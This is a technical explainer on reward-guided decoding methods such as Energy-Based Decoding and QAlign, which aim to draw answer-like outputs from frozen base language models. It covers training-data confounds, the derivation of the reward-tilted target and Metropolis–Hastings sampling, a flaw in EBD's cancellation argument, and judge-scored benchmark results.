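# Getting instruction-tuned behaviour from frozen base language models by reward-guided decoding

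## What a base model does with a question, and what decoding can change

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text by assigning a probability to everything that could follow the words it is given. Developers usually build one in two phases. In pretraining, they train the network only to predict the next word, using trillions of words of web pages, papers and code. In post-training, they train it further on instructions paired with good responses, and then on judgements about which responses are better. A base model has gone through pretraining only. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating base models, uses the term the same way. A post-trained model, often released as the "instruct" version, has gone through both phases.

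When someone asks a question, a post-trained model answers it, while a base model continues the text as if the question were part of a document, and the continuation may not contain an answer. Researchers have tried to close this gap without post-training by keeping the base model frozen, with its weights unchanged, and altering only how they generate text from it. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposed one such method, Energy-Based Decoding, which repeatedly regenerates the end of an answer and keeps or discards each new version based on a separate model's score.

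The training text explains much of the base model's behaviour. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents an open model from the Allen Institute for AI whose roughly six trillion tokens of pretraining text are about 76% web pages, 14% academic PDFs and 7% code. In text like this, a question may be followed by an answer, the next question in an exam paper or a list of references, so a good predictor gives each some probability. Post-training moves that probability towards answers. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the two kinds of data used for this in Alibaba's Qwen2 models. Demonstrations pair an instruction with a satisfactory response, and preference data pair an instruction with two responses, one marked as better.

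### Sampling and temperature

Both kinds of model produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. The Qwen3 models choose from a vocabulary of 151,669 of them. At each step the network computes a number for every token in the vocabulary and converts these numbers into probabilities. The decoder, the program that runs the model, draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats the step until it draws a special end token or reaches a length limit. For a prompt x and an answer y made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

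p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Direct decoding means running this procedure once and taking whatever comes out.

The usual control is temperature, written τ. The decoder divides the network's numbers z by τ before converting them to probabilities, so token i gets a probability proportional to exp(zᵢ/τ). At τ = 1 the model's probabilities are unchanged. At τ = 0.5, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three tokens become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As τ approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution.

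Lowering the temperature favours the base model's most likely continuation, whether or not it is what the user wanted. If an exam question is most likely to be followed by another exam question, a lower temperature produces more exam questions. Wang and colleagues raise this objection against every method that relies only on the base model's own probabilities, which is why they add an outside score.

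### Failures to answer, and wrong answers

The paper's appendix compares direct decoding with Energy-Based Decoding in 30 cases. The clearest failures come from Llama-3-8B, a base model from Meta, on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, labelled A to D. Asked which product forms when a copper reagent opens an epoxide ring, the model printed the word "Explanation", then a reference to an organic chemistry textbook with page numbers, and stopped. On a question about the energy spectrum of a nuclear decay, it chose "E", which was not an option. It did the same when asked to count the stereoisomers of a compound, and output only "E) 32", although 32 was option B. It produced an empty output for a question about electron scattering. For one about a cycloaddition reaction, it produced 482 tokens that repeated the question and ended in fragments of the options.

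Most of these would pass as text on some page. Question banks do cite textbooks, and plenty of multiple-choice tests have a fifth option.

Qwen3-8B-Base, from Alibaba, fails differently in the same appendix. It usually tries to solve the problem but makes a mistake. Asked for a sum of high powers of a 2 × 2 matrix, for instance, it got a sign wrong in the characteristic polynomial and carried the error through to the end. It rarely continues the prompt. Twice it first added to the prompt, once with "Also, write an incorrect answer" and once with a request for the source of the problem, but it then worked through the mathematics anyway.

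Wang and colleagues picked these cases, so the examples illustrate types of failure but not their frequency. The same paper also reports how often two models boxed their answers on Math500, a set of 500 mathematics problems that call for a final answer in a box. Llama-3-8B did so in 3.2% of its direct outputs and Qwen2.5-7B, an older Alibaba base model, in 75.2%.

### What a low score means

Most language model benchmarks are designed for models that answer the question. A base model that scores badly may lack the ability being tested, or it may have the ability but not produce an answer that can be graded. Direct decoding produces one output per question, and that output scores zero in either case, so the score doesn't show which is true.

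With direct decoding, Llama-3-8B scores 15.2% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from picking letters at random. A score below chance has little to do with how much science the model knows, and it isn't evidence that the model has knowledge it fails to express. A system with no scientific knowledge would beat Llama-3-8B's score by almost ten points if forced to print one of the four letters every time. So a gain on a multiple-choice test needs to be compared with guessing before it counts as recovered ability.

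In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) show that changing only the text around a question can greatly change a model's score. They ran Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, on five mathematics benchmarks, with greedy decoding and the same weights throughout. The model averaged 38.2% with the bare question, 26.5% with the Qwen chat format, 23.8% with four worked examples before the question, and 0.0% with a format that describes a conversation between a user and an assistant. Testing only the last format would have suggested that the model could not do mathematics.

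Sampling many answers and selecting among them makes gains even harder to interpret, because selection can also correct ordinary mistakes. If a model gets a sign wrong in most attempts and right in a few, selecting the good attempts raises its score. That is a real improvement, but it is hard to describe as getting the model to respond to a question it had previously failed to address. Based on the appendix, the gains on Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B-Base may well have different causes.

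### "Base" is not a clean category

The contrast between the Llama and Qwen failures probably comes more from training data than from decoding. Many developers now add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and post-training, in which they train on a smaller, more selective mixture. The term has no standard definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out, but the mixture often includes text formatted as instructions. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes such data as a warm-up for later tasks. Developers generally still call the resulting model a base model.

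*Olmo 3* gives the most exact account. Its developers kept question-and-answer and chat data out of the main pretraining stage, partly because such data has "an outsized impact on evaluation results". They then included it in a midtraining mixture of 100 billion tokens. Instruction data makes up 6.1% of that mixture, including 1.1% from a dataset built for post-training an earlier model. Worked reasoning traces, largely written by other AI models, add about 8%, and synthetic question-and-answer text about 14%. The developers say they added the instructions and traces to prepare the model for post-training. In a trial on an intermediate mixture, with the total number of tokens held constant, adding them also raised the average on the developers' base-model benchmarks from 48.8 to 50.7 and the mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7.

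A side experiment in the same work shows the model reproducing text from late in its training. When the developers left in the special markers that separate chat turns, the model printed them in its answers, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, dropped from 49.4% to zero. The developers attribute the drop mainly to the scoring program's failure to find the answers. They replaced the markers with blank lines.

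Alibaba's documentation also describes instruction data in pretraining, though less precisely. Yang and colleagues state that the Qwen2 developers mixed in such data to improve instruction-following, as they had in earlier Qwen models. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) reports that the team used post-trained Qwen2 models to generate synthetic pretraining text. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes trillions of tokens of synthetic text, in formats that included question-answering and instructions. A second pretraining stage of about five trillion tokens then raised the share of synthetic and reasoning text. The Qwen Team give no figure for the instructions alone and do not tie them to a particular stage, so the evidence shows that pretraining included instruction-like text, but not how much or how late.

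Base models differ widely in how often they try to answer a question given on its own. Liu and colleagues gave several base models 500 mathematics questions with no surrounding text and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each output attempted an answer or continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models attempted an answer every time. The much larger DeepSeek-V3-Base did so least often, and Liu and colleagues call it "a nearly pure base model". They suspect that the Qwen2.5 developers pretrained on questions joined to their answers. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) offers the same explanation for why Qwen2.5 base models obey an instruction to put the final answer in a box, while Llama 3 base models do so inconsistently. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) also reports strong instruction-following in the Qwen2.5 base models.

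Wang and colleagues use five base models in their main experiments, including three (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B-Base and Olmo-3-7B) whose developers included instruction data in training before the post-training stage. Three of the paper's authors belong to the Qwen Team. When reward-guided decoding makes one of these three models answer well, it may be bringing out behaviour the model had already learned from instruction data. The result would still be useful to anyone running the model, but it would be weak evidence about what a model learns from predicting ordinary text. Comparisons across models are also harder to interpret, since a difference in how much two base models gain can come from their data as easily as from the decoding method. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same problem in reinforcement learning research, calling contamination of the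 Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 base models a substantial confounder in early studies, some of which found that scores rose even when the training rewards were random.

### Reward models and best-of-N

The outside score comes from a reward model. This is a separate network, usually a language model adapted to output a single number, which takes a prompt and a complete answer and returns a score r(x, y). To train one, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt with a label for the better one. The labels can come from people, as when the annotators for Qwen2 ranked several responses by preference. They can also come from another AI model acting as judge, or from automatic checks, for example by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one. Training then typically fits the scores to a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model:

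P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)]))

Under this formula, two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer that scores two points higher should win about 88% of comparisons. Only score gaps between answers to the same prompt matter, since adding ten points to the score of every answer to that prompt would not change any prediction. Raw scores therefore can't be compared across prompts.

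The simplest way to use a reward model at decoding time is best-of-N, which draws N independent answers from the base model, scores them all with the reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. The base model does not change, and the method can only return an answer that the base model drew. Its weakness with base models is that few draws may be usable. If each draw has probability q of being usable, the chance that at least one of N draws is usable is 1 − (1 − q)^N. With q = 0.032, the share of Llama-3-8B outputs with a boxed answer, the chance of at least one box is 12% for 4 draws, 41% for 16, and 88% for 64. These figures overstate how well the method works, since they treat every question as equally likely to get a box, and a box may hold a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues also object that independent draws are inefficient when most of them are continuations. Their method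 instead keeps the beginning of a promising answer and redraws the rest.

Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models*, sort training-free alignment methods by whether they act before, during or after decoding. Prompts with worked examples act before decoding. Methods in which a reward model steers the choice of tokens act during it, as do searches that build on best-of-N. "Training-free" describes only the model that produces the text. The reward model was trained on the same kind of preference data that developers use in post-training. Reward-guided decoding therefore needs no new training, but it still uses preference information, which it applies during sampling instead of storing it in the base model's weights. A score obtained this way depends on both the base model and the reward model. That hardly matters to someone who wants better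 outputs, but it does matter for the claim by Wang and colleagues that the method gives a fairer evaluation of the base model.

Reward-guided decoding can be tested on open-ended tasks, such as writing and advice, which have no single right answer, so a judge scores the outputs. Higher scores can show that outputs have become more like the answers the judge prefers, though the judge and the reward model may favour the same features. Checkable tasks such as mathematics and code need no judge, but gains there can mix recovered ability with better formatting and luckier guesses. Experiments that sample by the base model's own likelihood, with no reward model, test whether the outside score is needed. Comparisons with prompts and small tuned models test whether a method that uses less computation would do as well. A steered base model could match its post-trained counterpart's average score while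 succeeding on different questions, so their resemblance needs to be measured directly. Finally, experiments on reward error and computation show how strongly a decoder can select for the score before true quality stops improving, and how much computation that takes.

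## The reward-tilted target and the sampler that approximates it

Reward-guided decoding involves choosing a target distribution over answers and a way to sample from it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, recommend treating these choices separately, since a decoder can target the wrong distribution or fail to sample accurately from the right one. Energy-Based Decoding (EBD), the method of Wang and colleagues, targets a distribution well known in reinforcement learning, but its sampler has only a few steps to approach it.

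### Deriving the target

A decoder could simply search for the answer with the highest reward-model score. Wang and colleagues avoid this because the top-scoring text may be an oddity that the reward model overrates and that the base model would almost never write. They look for a distribution q over answers that scores well on average while staying close to the base model's distribution p:

maximise E_q[S(y)] − (1/β) × KL(q ‖ p)

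Here S(y) is the score of answer y, and E_q[S(y)] is the average score of answers drawn from q. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far q has moved from p:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y | x) × log[q(y | x) / p(y | x)]

The sum is over all possible answers, and the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If the base model gives an answer 2% of the time and q gives it every time, the divergence is log 50, or about 3.9.

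The distribution that maximises this objective is

π(y | x) = p(y | x) × exp(β × S(y)) / Z

where Z is the sum of p × exp(β × S) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the reward-tilted distribution. The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a compact version. Taking logarithms of the formula for π gives log p = log π − β × S + log Z. Substituting this into the definition of KL(q ‖ p) gives

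KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ π) + β × E_q[S(y)] − log Z

When this replaces the KL term in the objective, the average scores cancel, leaving

(1/β) × [log Z − KL(q ‖ π)]

Z does not depend on q, so raising this quantity requires lowering KL(q ‖ π), which reaches its minimum of zero when q equals π.

When β is close to zero, π is almost the base model's distribution. As β grows, π concentrates on the highest-scoring answers. In the extreme case, with no KL term, the best possible q puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer, even if the reward model is perfect. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse.

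Reinforcement learning from human feedback commonly maximises the same objective by changing a model's weights, so its ideal result is also a reward-tilted distribution. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as a Bayesian update, with the original model as the prior and the score as evidence. On this view, training adjusts the weights to bring the model's distribution close to π, while a decoding method samples approximately from π without changing the weights.

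EBD's target has the same form as the target of reinforcement learning in post-training, but the two start from different distributions and usually use different reward models, so EBD's target may not match the post-trained model's distribution. In post-training, reinforcement learning usually comes after training on demonstrations, so its KL penalty keeps the model close to one that already answers questions. In EBD, the same penalty keeps the output close to a base model that may not answer them.

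### An example with three answers

Suppose a base model can respond to a question in only three ways. It can continue the text without answering, give a plain answer, or give a good answer. The table shows how often the base model produces each response, its score, and how often it would appear under the target and under best-of-4.

| Response | Score | Base model | Target, β = 1 | Target, β = 3.5 | Best-of-4 |
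|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | −1 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.001 | 0.66 |
| Plain answer | 1 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Good answer | 2 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.08 |

At β = 1 the continuation is still the most common output. The base model makes it 45 times as likely as the good answer, and the three-point gap in score multiplies the odds in favour of the good answer by exp(3β), which is only about 20. The good answer becomes the more likely of the two at a β of about 1.3. At β = 3.5, the value that Wang and colleagues use, the factor is about 36,000, and the continuation almost disappears.

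The base model's probabilities therefore keep the target away from strange text that happens to score well, but they also pull it towards continuations, which the method is meant to suppress. If β is too small, this problem remains. Even with a large β, two answers with the same score keep the relative odds that the base model gave them.

At β = 3.5, best-of-4 returns the good answer far less often than the target does, because all four draws are continuations 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Matching the target's rate would take about 110 draws.

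Best-of-N also has no fixed target, because raising N keeps moving the output towards higher scores and away from the base model (Faria and Smith, 2025, *Sample, Don't Search*). The same paper shows that, under some strong assumptions, each N corresponds roughly to a tilted distribution with its own β, which grows with N. A variant, soft best-of-N, does have a fixed target. It picks one of the N draws at random, with probability proportional to exp(β × score), and its output approaches π as N grows (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025, *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*). With four draws, it would still return a continuation at least 66% of the time in the example.

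### Metropolis–Hastings for text

Drawing from π exactly is impractical, since computing Z would mean scoring every possible answer. Metropolis–Hastings avoids this by only ever comparing two answers. It starts with some answer y, proposes a changed answer y′, and either moves to y′ or stays at y. The sequence of answers is called a chain. The probability of accepting the move is

min(1, [π(y′) × Q(y | y′)] / [π(y) × Q(y′ | y)])

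where Q(y′ | y) is the probability of proposing y′ when the chain is at y. Z appears in both π(y′) and π(y), so it cancels.

Once the chain has settled on the target, the rule keeps the proportions fixed because it makes moves between any two answers equally frequent in both directions. In the three-answer example at β = 3.5, if each proposal is a fresh draw from the base model, the acceptance probability simplifies to min(1, exp(β × score change)). The settled chain is at the good answer 89% of the time. From there, it proposes the plain answer 8% of the time and accepts this one-point drop in score 3% of the time, which gives about 0.0022 moves per step. It is at the plain answer 11% of the time. From there, it proposes the good answer 2% of the time and always accepts, which also gives about 0.0022 moves per step.

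To converge to the target from any starting answer, the chain must satisfy balance, be able to reach any answer from any other, and not cycle through answers in a fixed pattern. Even then, the guarantee holds only in the limit of many steps.

For text, a sampler's performance depends heavily on how it makes proposals. Earlier methods often changed one word at a time. In *QUEST*, a paper on machine translation, Faria, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) object that such small edits rarely produce plausible text and can trap the chain among bad sentences. Their sampler picks a position in the current translation, deletes everything from there on, and has the language model write a new ending. Because the model writes each ending as it normally would, the proposals are fluent, and a cut at the start can lead to any text the model can produce. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses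 the same method. EBD does too, but restricts where the cuts can be made.

### EBD step by step

With its default settings, EBD handles each prompt as follows:

1. The base model writes four complete answers at temperature 1, each with a limit of 3,072 tokens.
2. The reward model scores all four. The decoder computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these scores and keeps both fixed from then on. It converts every raw score R into S = (R − μ)/σ.
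3. The chain starts from the highest-scoring of the four answers.
4. The decoder divides the current answer into 12 consecutive blocks and picks one of the block boundaries at random, each with equal probability. It keeps the text before that boundary, and the base model writes a new ending.
5. The reward model scores the complete new answer. The decoder accepts it with probability min(1, exp(3.5 × change in S)), and otherwise keeps the old one.
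6. After 12 rounds of steps 4 and 5, the decoder returns the current answer.

Suppose the four starting answers have raw scores of 1, 2, 2 and 3. Their standard deviation is about 0.82, and the chain starts from the answer that scored 3. A new version scoring 3.5 would always replace it. A version scoring 2.67 is 0.4 standard deviations worse, so the decoder accepts it with probability exp(−1.4), or about 25%. The probability falls to 3% for a drop of one standard deviation and below 0.1% for a drop of two. The decoder therefore often accepts slightly worse versions, which lets the chain leave an answer that scores well but has no better versions nearby. As a result, the returned answer may not be the best one the decoder has seen.

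The procedure calls the reward model 16 times. Its 12 rounds cut the answer about halfway through on average, so if lengths stay similar, they generate about as much text as six full answers. With the four starting answers, the total is about ten. Best-of-10 or best-of-16 would therefore be a fairer comparison for EBD than a single direct answer.

### Why the base model's probabilities cancel

The acceptance rule in step 5 uses only scores, even though the target also depends on the base model's probability for the whole answer. Wang and colleagues explain this with a result they call proposal-prior cancellation.

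Let a be the text before the cut, b the old ending and b′ the new one. The current answer is a followed by b, and the proposal is a followed by b′. Because a language model writes from left to right, its probability for each answer splits into two factors:

p(y) = p(a) × p(b | a)

p(y′) = p(a) × p(b′ | a)

To propose y′, the decoder must choose this cut and the base model must then write b′. If P(cut | y) is the probability of choosing the cut when the chain is at y, the proposal has probability P(cut | y) × p(b′ | a). The reverse proposal has probability P(cut | y′) × p(b | a). Putting all of this into the Metropolis–Hastings ratio gives

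[p(a) × p(b′ | a) × exp(β × S(y′)) × P(cut | y′) × p(b | a)] / [p(a) × p(b | a) × exp(β × S(y)) × P(cut | y) × p(b′ | a)]

Every factor involving p appears in both the numerator and the denominator. What remains is

exp(β × [S(y′) − S(y)]) × P(cut | y′) / P(cut | y)

If the cut has the same probability in both directions, the last fraction equals one and only the change in score remains, as in step 5. The decoder then only needs the base model to generate endings, and doesn't have to compute an answer's probability under the base model.

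The cancellation depends on two conditions, one on the model that writes new endings and the other on the cut. The model must be the same as the one in the target, with the same temperature, stopping rule and length limit. If it wrote endings at a lower temperature while the target used temperature 1, p(b | a) would no longer cancel, and the decoder would have to track both sets of probabilities. Power sampling, which uses no reward model, has to track both because its proposals come from a different distribution than its target.

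### The length ratio in QAlign

Faria and Smith published QAlign in April 2025, about a year before EBD. QAlign has the same kind of target as EBD and uses the same cut-and-rewrite move, which Faria and Smith take from QUEST. Wang and colleagues cite neither QAlign nor QUEST, although both have acceptance rules very close to EBD's.

QAlign starts from a single draw and chooses the cut uniformly among all token positions in the current answer. A particular position then has probability 1/|y| in an answer of |y| tokens and 1/|y′| in the proposal, so the fraction in the ratio does not disappear. The acceptance probability is

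min(1, exp(β × [r(y′) − r(y)]) × |y| / |y′|)

where r is the reward model's score. For a proposal that lengthens an answer from 240 to 300 tokens, the extra factor is 0.8. For one that halves the length, it is 2. The correction is needed because a longer answer has more places to cut, so the decoder is less likely to pick the one that would take it back. If QAlign left the factor out, the chain would settle on a distribution that multiplies the target probability of each answer by its length. This is a special case of the rule in QUEST, where Faria and colleagues keep the ratio of cut probabilities in its general form.

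EBD returns the final answer in its chain, whereas QAlign chooses from the answers collected along the chain. For questions with a definite answer, QAlign takes a majority vote. For open-ended tasks, it picks the answer whose wording overlaps most with the others. The QAlign experiments use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a fine-tuned Tülu 3 model, both already trained to follow instructions.

### Where the cancellation in EBD fails

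Wang and colleagues call their cancellation "exact and complete" because, they argue, the choice of cut does not depend on the answer. They add that if the cutting rule did depend on the current answer, its probabilities would have to stay in the ratio. The lemma is correct under its stated condition, but their algorithm as written does not meet that condition.

The algorithm divides the current answer into blocks, so the boundaries depend on that answer's length. With 12 equal blocks, a 240-token answer has a boundary every 20 tokens. Suppose the decoder cuts it at token 60 and the base model writes an ending that brings the total to 300 tokens. The new answer has a boundary every 25 tokens, which includes 50 and 75 but not 60, so the decoder could not make the reverse move with the same cut. Because P(cut | y′) is zero, a strict Metropolis–Hastings rule would reject the proposal whatever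 its score, but EBD may accept it.

If the start of the answer counts as a boundary, the two answers share only the cuts at tokens 0, 100 and 200. The other nine boundaries of the 240-token answer fail the condition for this pair. Identifying the cut by its block number doesn't help either, because the third boundary after the start falls at token 60 in one answer and token 75 in the other, and the two texts have already diverged by then.

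The pseudocode implies this problem, but Wang and colleagues do not discuss it, and its practical effect is unmeasured. It probably favours longer answers, because EBD spreads its boundaries evenly along the answer, much like the cuts in QAlign, but has no length ratio to compensate. If the boundaries behaved exactly like QAlign's cuts, doubling an answer's length would help it as much as raising its score by 0.2 standard deviations at β = 3.5. That advantage is small compared with the score differences that decide most proposals, but it could matter on tasks where a judge also favours longer answers.

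The flaw would be easy to repair. The decoder could keep choosing uniformly over token positions and add QAlign's length ratio. It could also choose from fixed positions, such as every 256 tokens up to the limit, and do nothing if the chosen position lies beyond the end of the answer. The second option would make the cancellation exact, but the decoder could then rewrite a 240-token answer only from the beginning. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) confirms that the cut probabilities cancel when the sampler chooses uniformly over a fixed length, as power sampling does at each stage.

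### A target that changes from run to run

The standardisation in step 2 also affects the target. Dividing by σ makes the effective strength of the tilt 3.5/σ in terms of the reward model's raw scores, and σ comes from only four random answers. Subtracting the mean has no effect, because the acceptance rule uses only the change in score.

Suppose the starting answers in one run have raw scores of −1, −1, 1 and 2. Their standard deviation is 1.5, the effective β is 2.3, and the decoder accepts a drop of 0.1 about 79% of the time. In another run on the same prompt, all four starting answers are continuations, with scores of −1.1, −1.0, −1.0 and −0.9. The standard deviation is now 0.08 and the effective β is 43, so the decoder accepts the same drop only 1.4% of the time. If all four scores were equal, the formula would divide by zero.

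The variation is large even without such extreme cases. If raw scores followed a normal distribution with a true standard deviation of 1, the effective β would range from about 2.2 to 10.2 in the middle 90% of runs. Wang and colleagues note that the score stays fixed once the starting answers are drawn, so each run has a definite target. But repeated runs on one prompt have different targets, and their combined outputs do not follow any single tilted distribution with β = 3.5.

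Standardising helps one β work for every prompt, since raw reward scores can vary much more for one prompt than for another. But the tilt is strongest when the four answers score about the same, which can happen because all of them are bad. The chain then accepts almost nothing except higher-scoring answers, and the base model's probabilities give little protection against errors in the reward model. A larger starting pool, or a σ estimated over many prompts, would make the tilt steadier.

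### How far twelve rounds can go

A correct acceptance rule guarantees samples from the target only in the long run, but EBD stops after 12 rounds. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the computation budget limits the method in practice. They do not measure how close the output comes to the target.

The target at β = 3.5 is demanding. If the standardised scores for a prompt followed a normal distribution, tilting it would raise the average score by 3.5 standard deviations, a level the base model would reach in about one draw in 4,300. In the three-answer example, even if every round rewrote the whole answer, the 16 draws would include the good answer only 28% of the time, though it makes up 89% of the target. Any larger gain has to come from keeping useful beginnings of answers.

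That works well when an answer starts sensibly and goes wrong later, as in the algebra mistakes that Qwen3-8B-Base made, but less well when the opening is the problem. If the start of the answer counts as one of 12 boundaries, there is a 35% chance that no round rewrites the opening. In the three-answer example, if a continuation could become an answer only through a complete rewrite, EBD would still return a continuation about 59% of the time, barely better than best-of-4. Real text doesn't always need a complete rewrite, since a model can still go on to answer the question after a poor opening. Wang and colleagues do not specify whether the start counts as a boundary. If it doesn't, the first token can never change, and the chain can never reach many answers, however long it runs.

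In the 30 example cases that Wang and colleagues picked, which may not be typical, the decoder accepted between 0% and 80% of proposals. At the median of 20%, the chain moved two or three times in 12 rounds. In two cases the decoder accepted nothing, so it returned the best of the four starting answers.

Their search over settings also suggests that the starting pool matters. The best accuracy from varying either β or the number of rounds was 0.792, while enlarging the pool to 25 answers gave 0.814. They still use four by default, which saves computation. It would be useful to know how much of EBD's gain remains when best-of-N gets the same computation, since the acceptance rates and this search are both consistent with much of the gain coming from selection among the first draws.

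### Guiding each token

Another family of methods applies the reward while the model is writing. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, describe the usual rule. For each candidate next token, the decoder adds the reward model's score for the text so far, including that token, to the base model's log-probability:

log p(token | text so far) + β × r(text so far + token)

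It then picks the token with the highest total, or samples a token with probability proportional to the exponential of its total. It generates the answer in a single pass, without proposing or rejecting candidates.

The rule generally gives a different distribution from π, although it looks like the formula for π applied one token at a time. To sample from π exactly, the decoder would have to multiply each token's probability by the average of exp(β × S) over all the complete answers that could follow it. Suppose that in the three-answer example every continuation starts with "Question" and both answers start with "The". The base model gives "The" a probability of 0.10. At β = 3.5, the average of exp(β × S) is about 246 after "The" and 0.03 after "Question", so the exact rule would choose "The" 99.9% of the time. Computing these averages requires knowing what the model would go on to write.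 Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* that the sum over all possible futures is intractable and that token-level methods do not match the exact probabilities.

These samplers instead use the reward model's score for the unfinished text, but that score may mean very little. Reward models are normally trained only on comparisons between complete answers, and Rashid and colleagues prove that a model can fit such comparisons perfectly while giving arbitrary scores to partial text. In their example, the reward model gives every unfinished answer a score of zero and a meaningful score only at the last token, so a decoder guided by it would behave exactly like the base model until then.

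Nikulkov (2026) measured the extent of this problem in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*. He trained seven reward models in the standard way, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and tested how often each picked the better answer in pairs from a preference dataset. They were right 84% to 94% of the time on complete answers, but only 48% to 60% of the time when given just the first half of each answer, where guessing would give 50%. The low accuracy comes largely from the training method rather than from a lack of useful information in the first halves, since a modified method raised the largest model's accuracy on them from 60% to 89% without changing its accuracy on complete answers.

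Training the reward model on partial text helps, but it doesn't recover the exact target. Rashid and colleagues train a reward model on beginnings of answers, giving each the label of its full answer. They show that the resulting decoder follows a ratio of two tilted distributions, one for each length of text. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes scoring a beginning by the best answer that could follow it. This is correct only in the limit of very large β, because it ignores how unlikely the base model may be to write that answer. Nikulkov points out that the expected score of a beginning also depends on which model will finish it. This is a difficulty for base models, since a promising first sentence should score lower if the model tends to drift off topic afterwards.

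EBD and QAlign avoid the problem by scoring only complete answers, so they can use an ordinary reward model unchanged. However, they have to finish every proposal before scoring it. Token-level guidance generates only one answer but needs many more reward evaluations. With ten candidates per token, a 300-token answer takes 3,000 evaluations, compared with 16 for EBD, although most of the 3,000 cover shorter text.

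## Results on open-ended tasks scored by a judge

Wang and colleagues tested EBD on three open-ended benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0, MT-Bench and WritingBench, all of which use another language model to judge the answers. EBD raised the scores of all five base models on every benchmark, but the gains differ greatly between models, and a higher score from a judge can have several causes.

### How the benchmarks work

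AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts that resemble the requests people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with a reference answer that GPT-4 Turbo also generated. The judge receives the two answers in random order and outputs a probability that the tested one is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities over all prompts, so a model as good as the reference scores 50%.

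The judge tends to prefer longer answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured this by changing only the instructions to the tested model. When they told GPT-4 Turbo to give as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they told it to be concise, the win rate fell to 22.9%. To correct for this, they fit a regression to the judge's choices:

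log-odds of winning = model term + length term + prompt-difficulty term

The length term depends on the difference in length between the two answers and levels off when the difference is large. Setting it to zero estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. With this adjustment, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranges only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same instructions.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. In one, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 grades each reply out of 10, and the score is the average of the 160 grades. The benchmark tests how well a model follows instructions over two turns, and a poor first reply can spoil the second because it stays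 in the conversation. Three of the eight categories are reasoning, mathematics and coding, so the benchmark isn't purely open-ended. GPT-4 was a poor judge of mathematics in 2023. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the standard prompt, and in 3 of 20 when it first wrote its own solution for reference.

*WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,239 writing tasks in areas such as finance, law, education and fiction. The prompts average 1,546 tokens, since many include source material. For each task, a language model writes five criteria, a judge grades the answer from 1 to 10 on each, and the score is the average. Answers score well when they meet the request, including its style, format and length, and use the source material well. To reduce costs, Wu and colleagues also trained a dedicated judge from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

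### EBD's scores

In the table, the first number in each cell is the score with direct decoding and the second is the score with EBD.

| Base model | AlpacaEval 2.0 (0–100) | MT-Bench (1–10) | WritingBench (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.5 → 3.9 | 3.0 → 3.7 | 1.7 → 2.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.2 → 7.2 | 2.9 → 4.2 | 1.9 → 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 → 21.0 | 5.4 → 6.9 | 3.2 → 4.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 8.8 → 44.5 | 6.1 → 7.7 | 5.2 → 5.9 |
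| Olmo-3-7B | 14.6 → 28.2 | 6.3 → 7.3 | 3.3 → 4.6 |

On AlpacaEval, Qwen3-8B-Base started almost level with Qwen2.5-7B and ended with more than twice its score. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, had a win rate of 29.0% before the length adjustment and 40.4% after it on Dubois and colleagues' March 2024 leaderboard. If the judge and reference were the standard ones, Qwen3-8B-Base did better than Claude 3 Opus with or without the length adjustment. However, Wang and colleagues do not name the judge for any of the three benchmarks, and they describe the AlpacaEval figure only as the "benchmark standard score", without specifying whether it includes the length adjustment.

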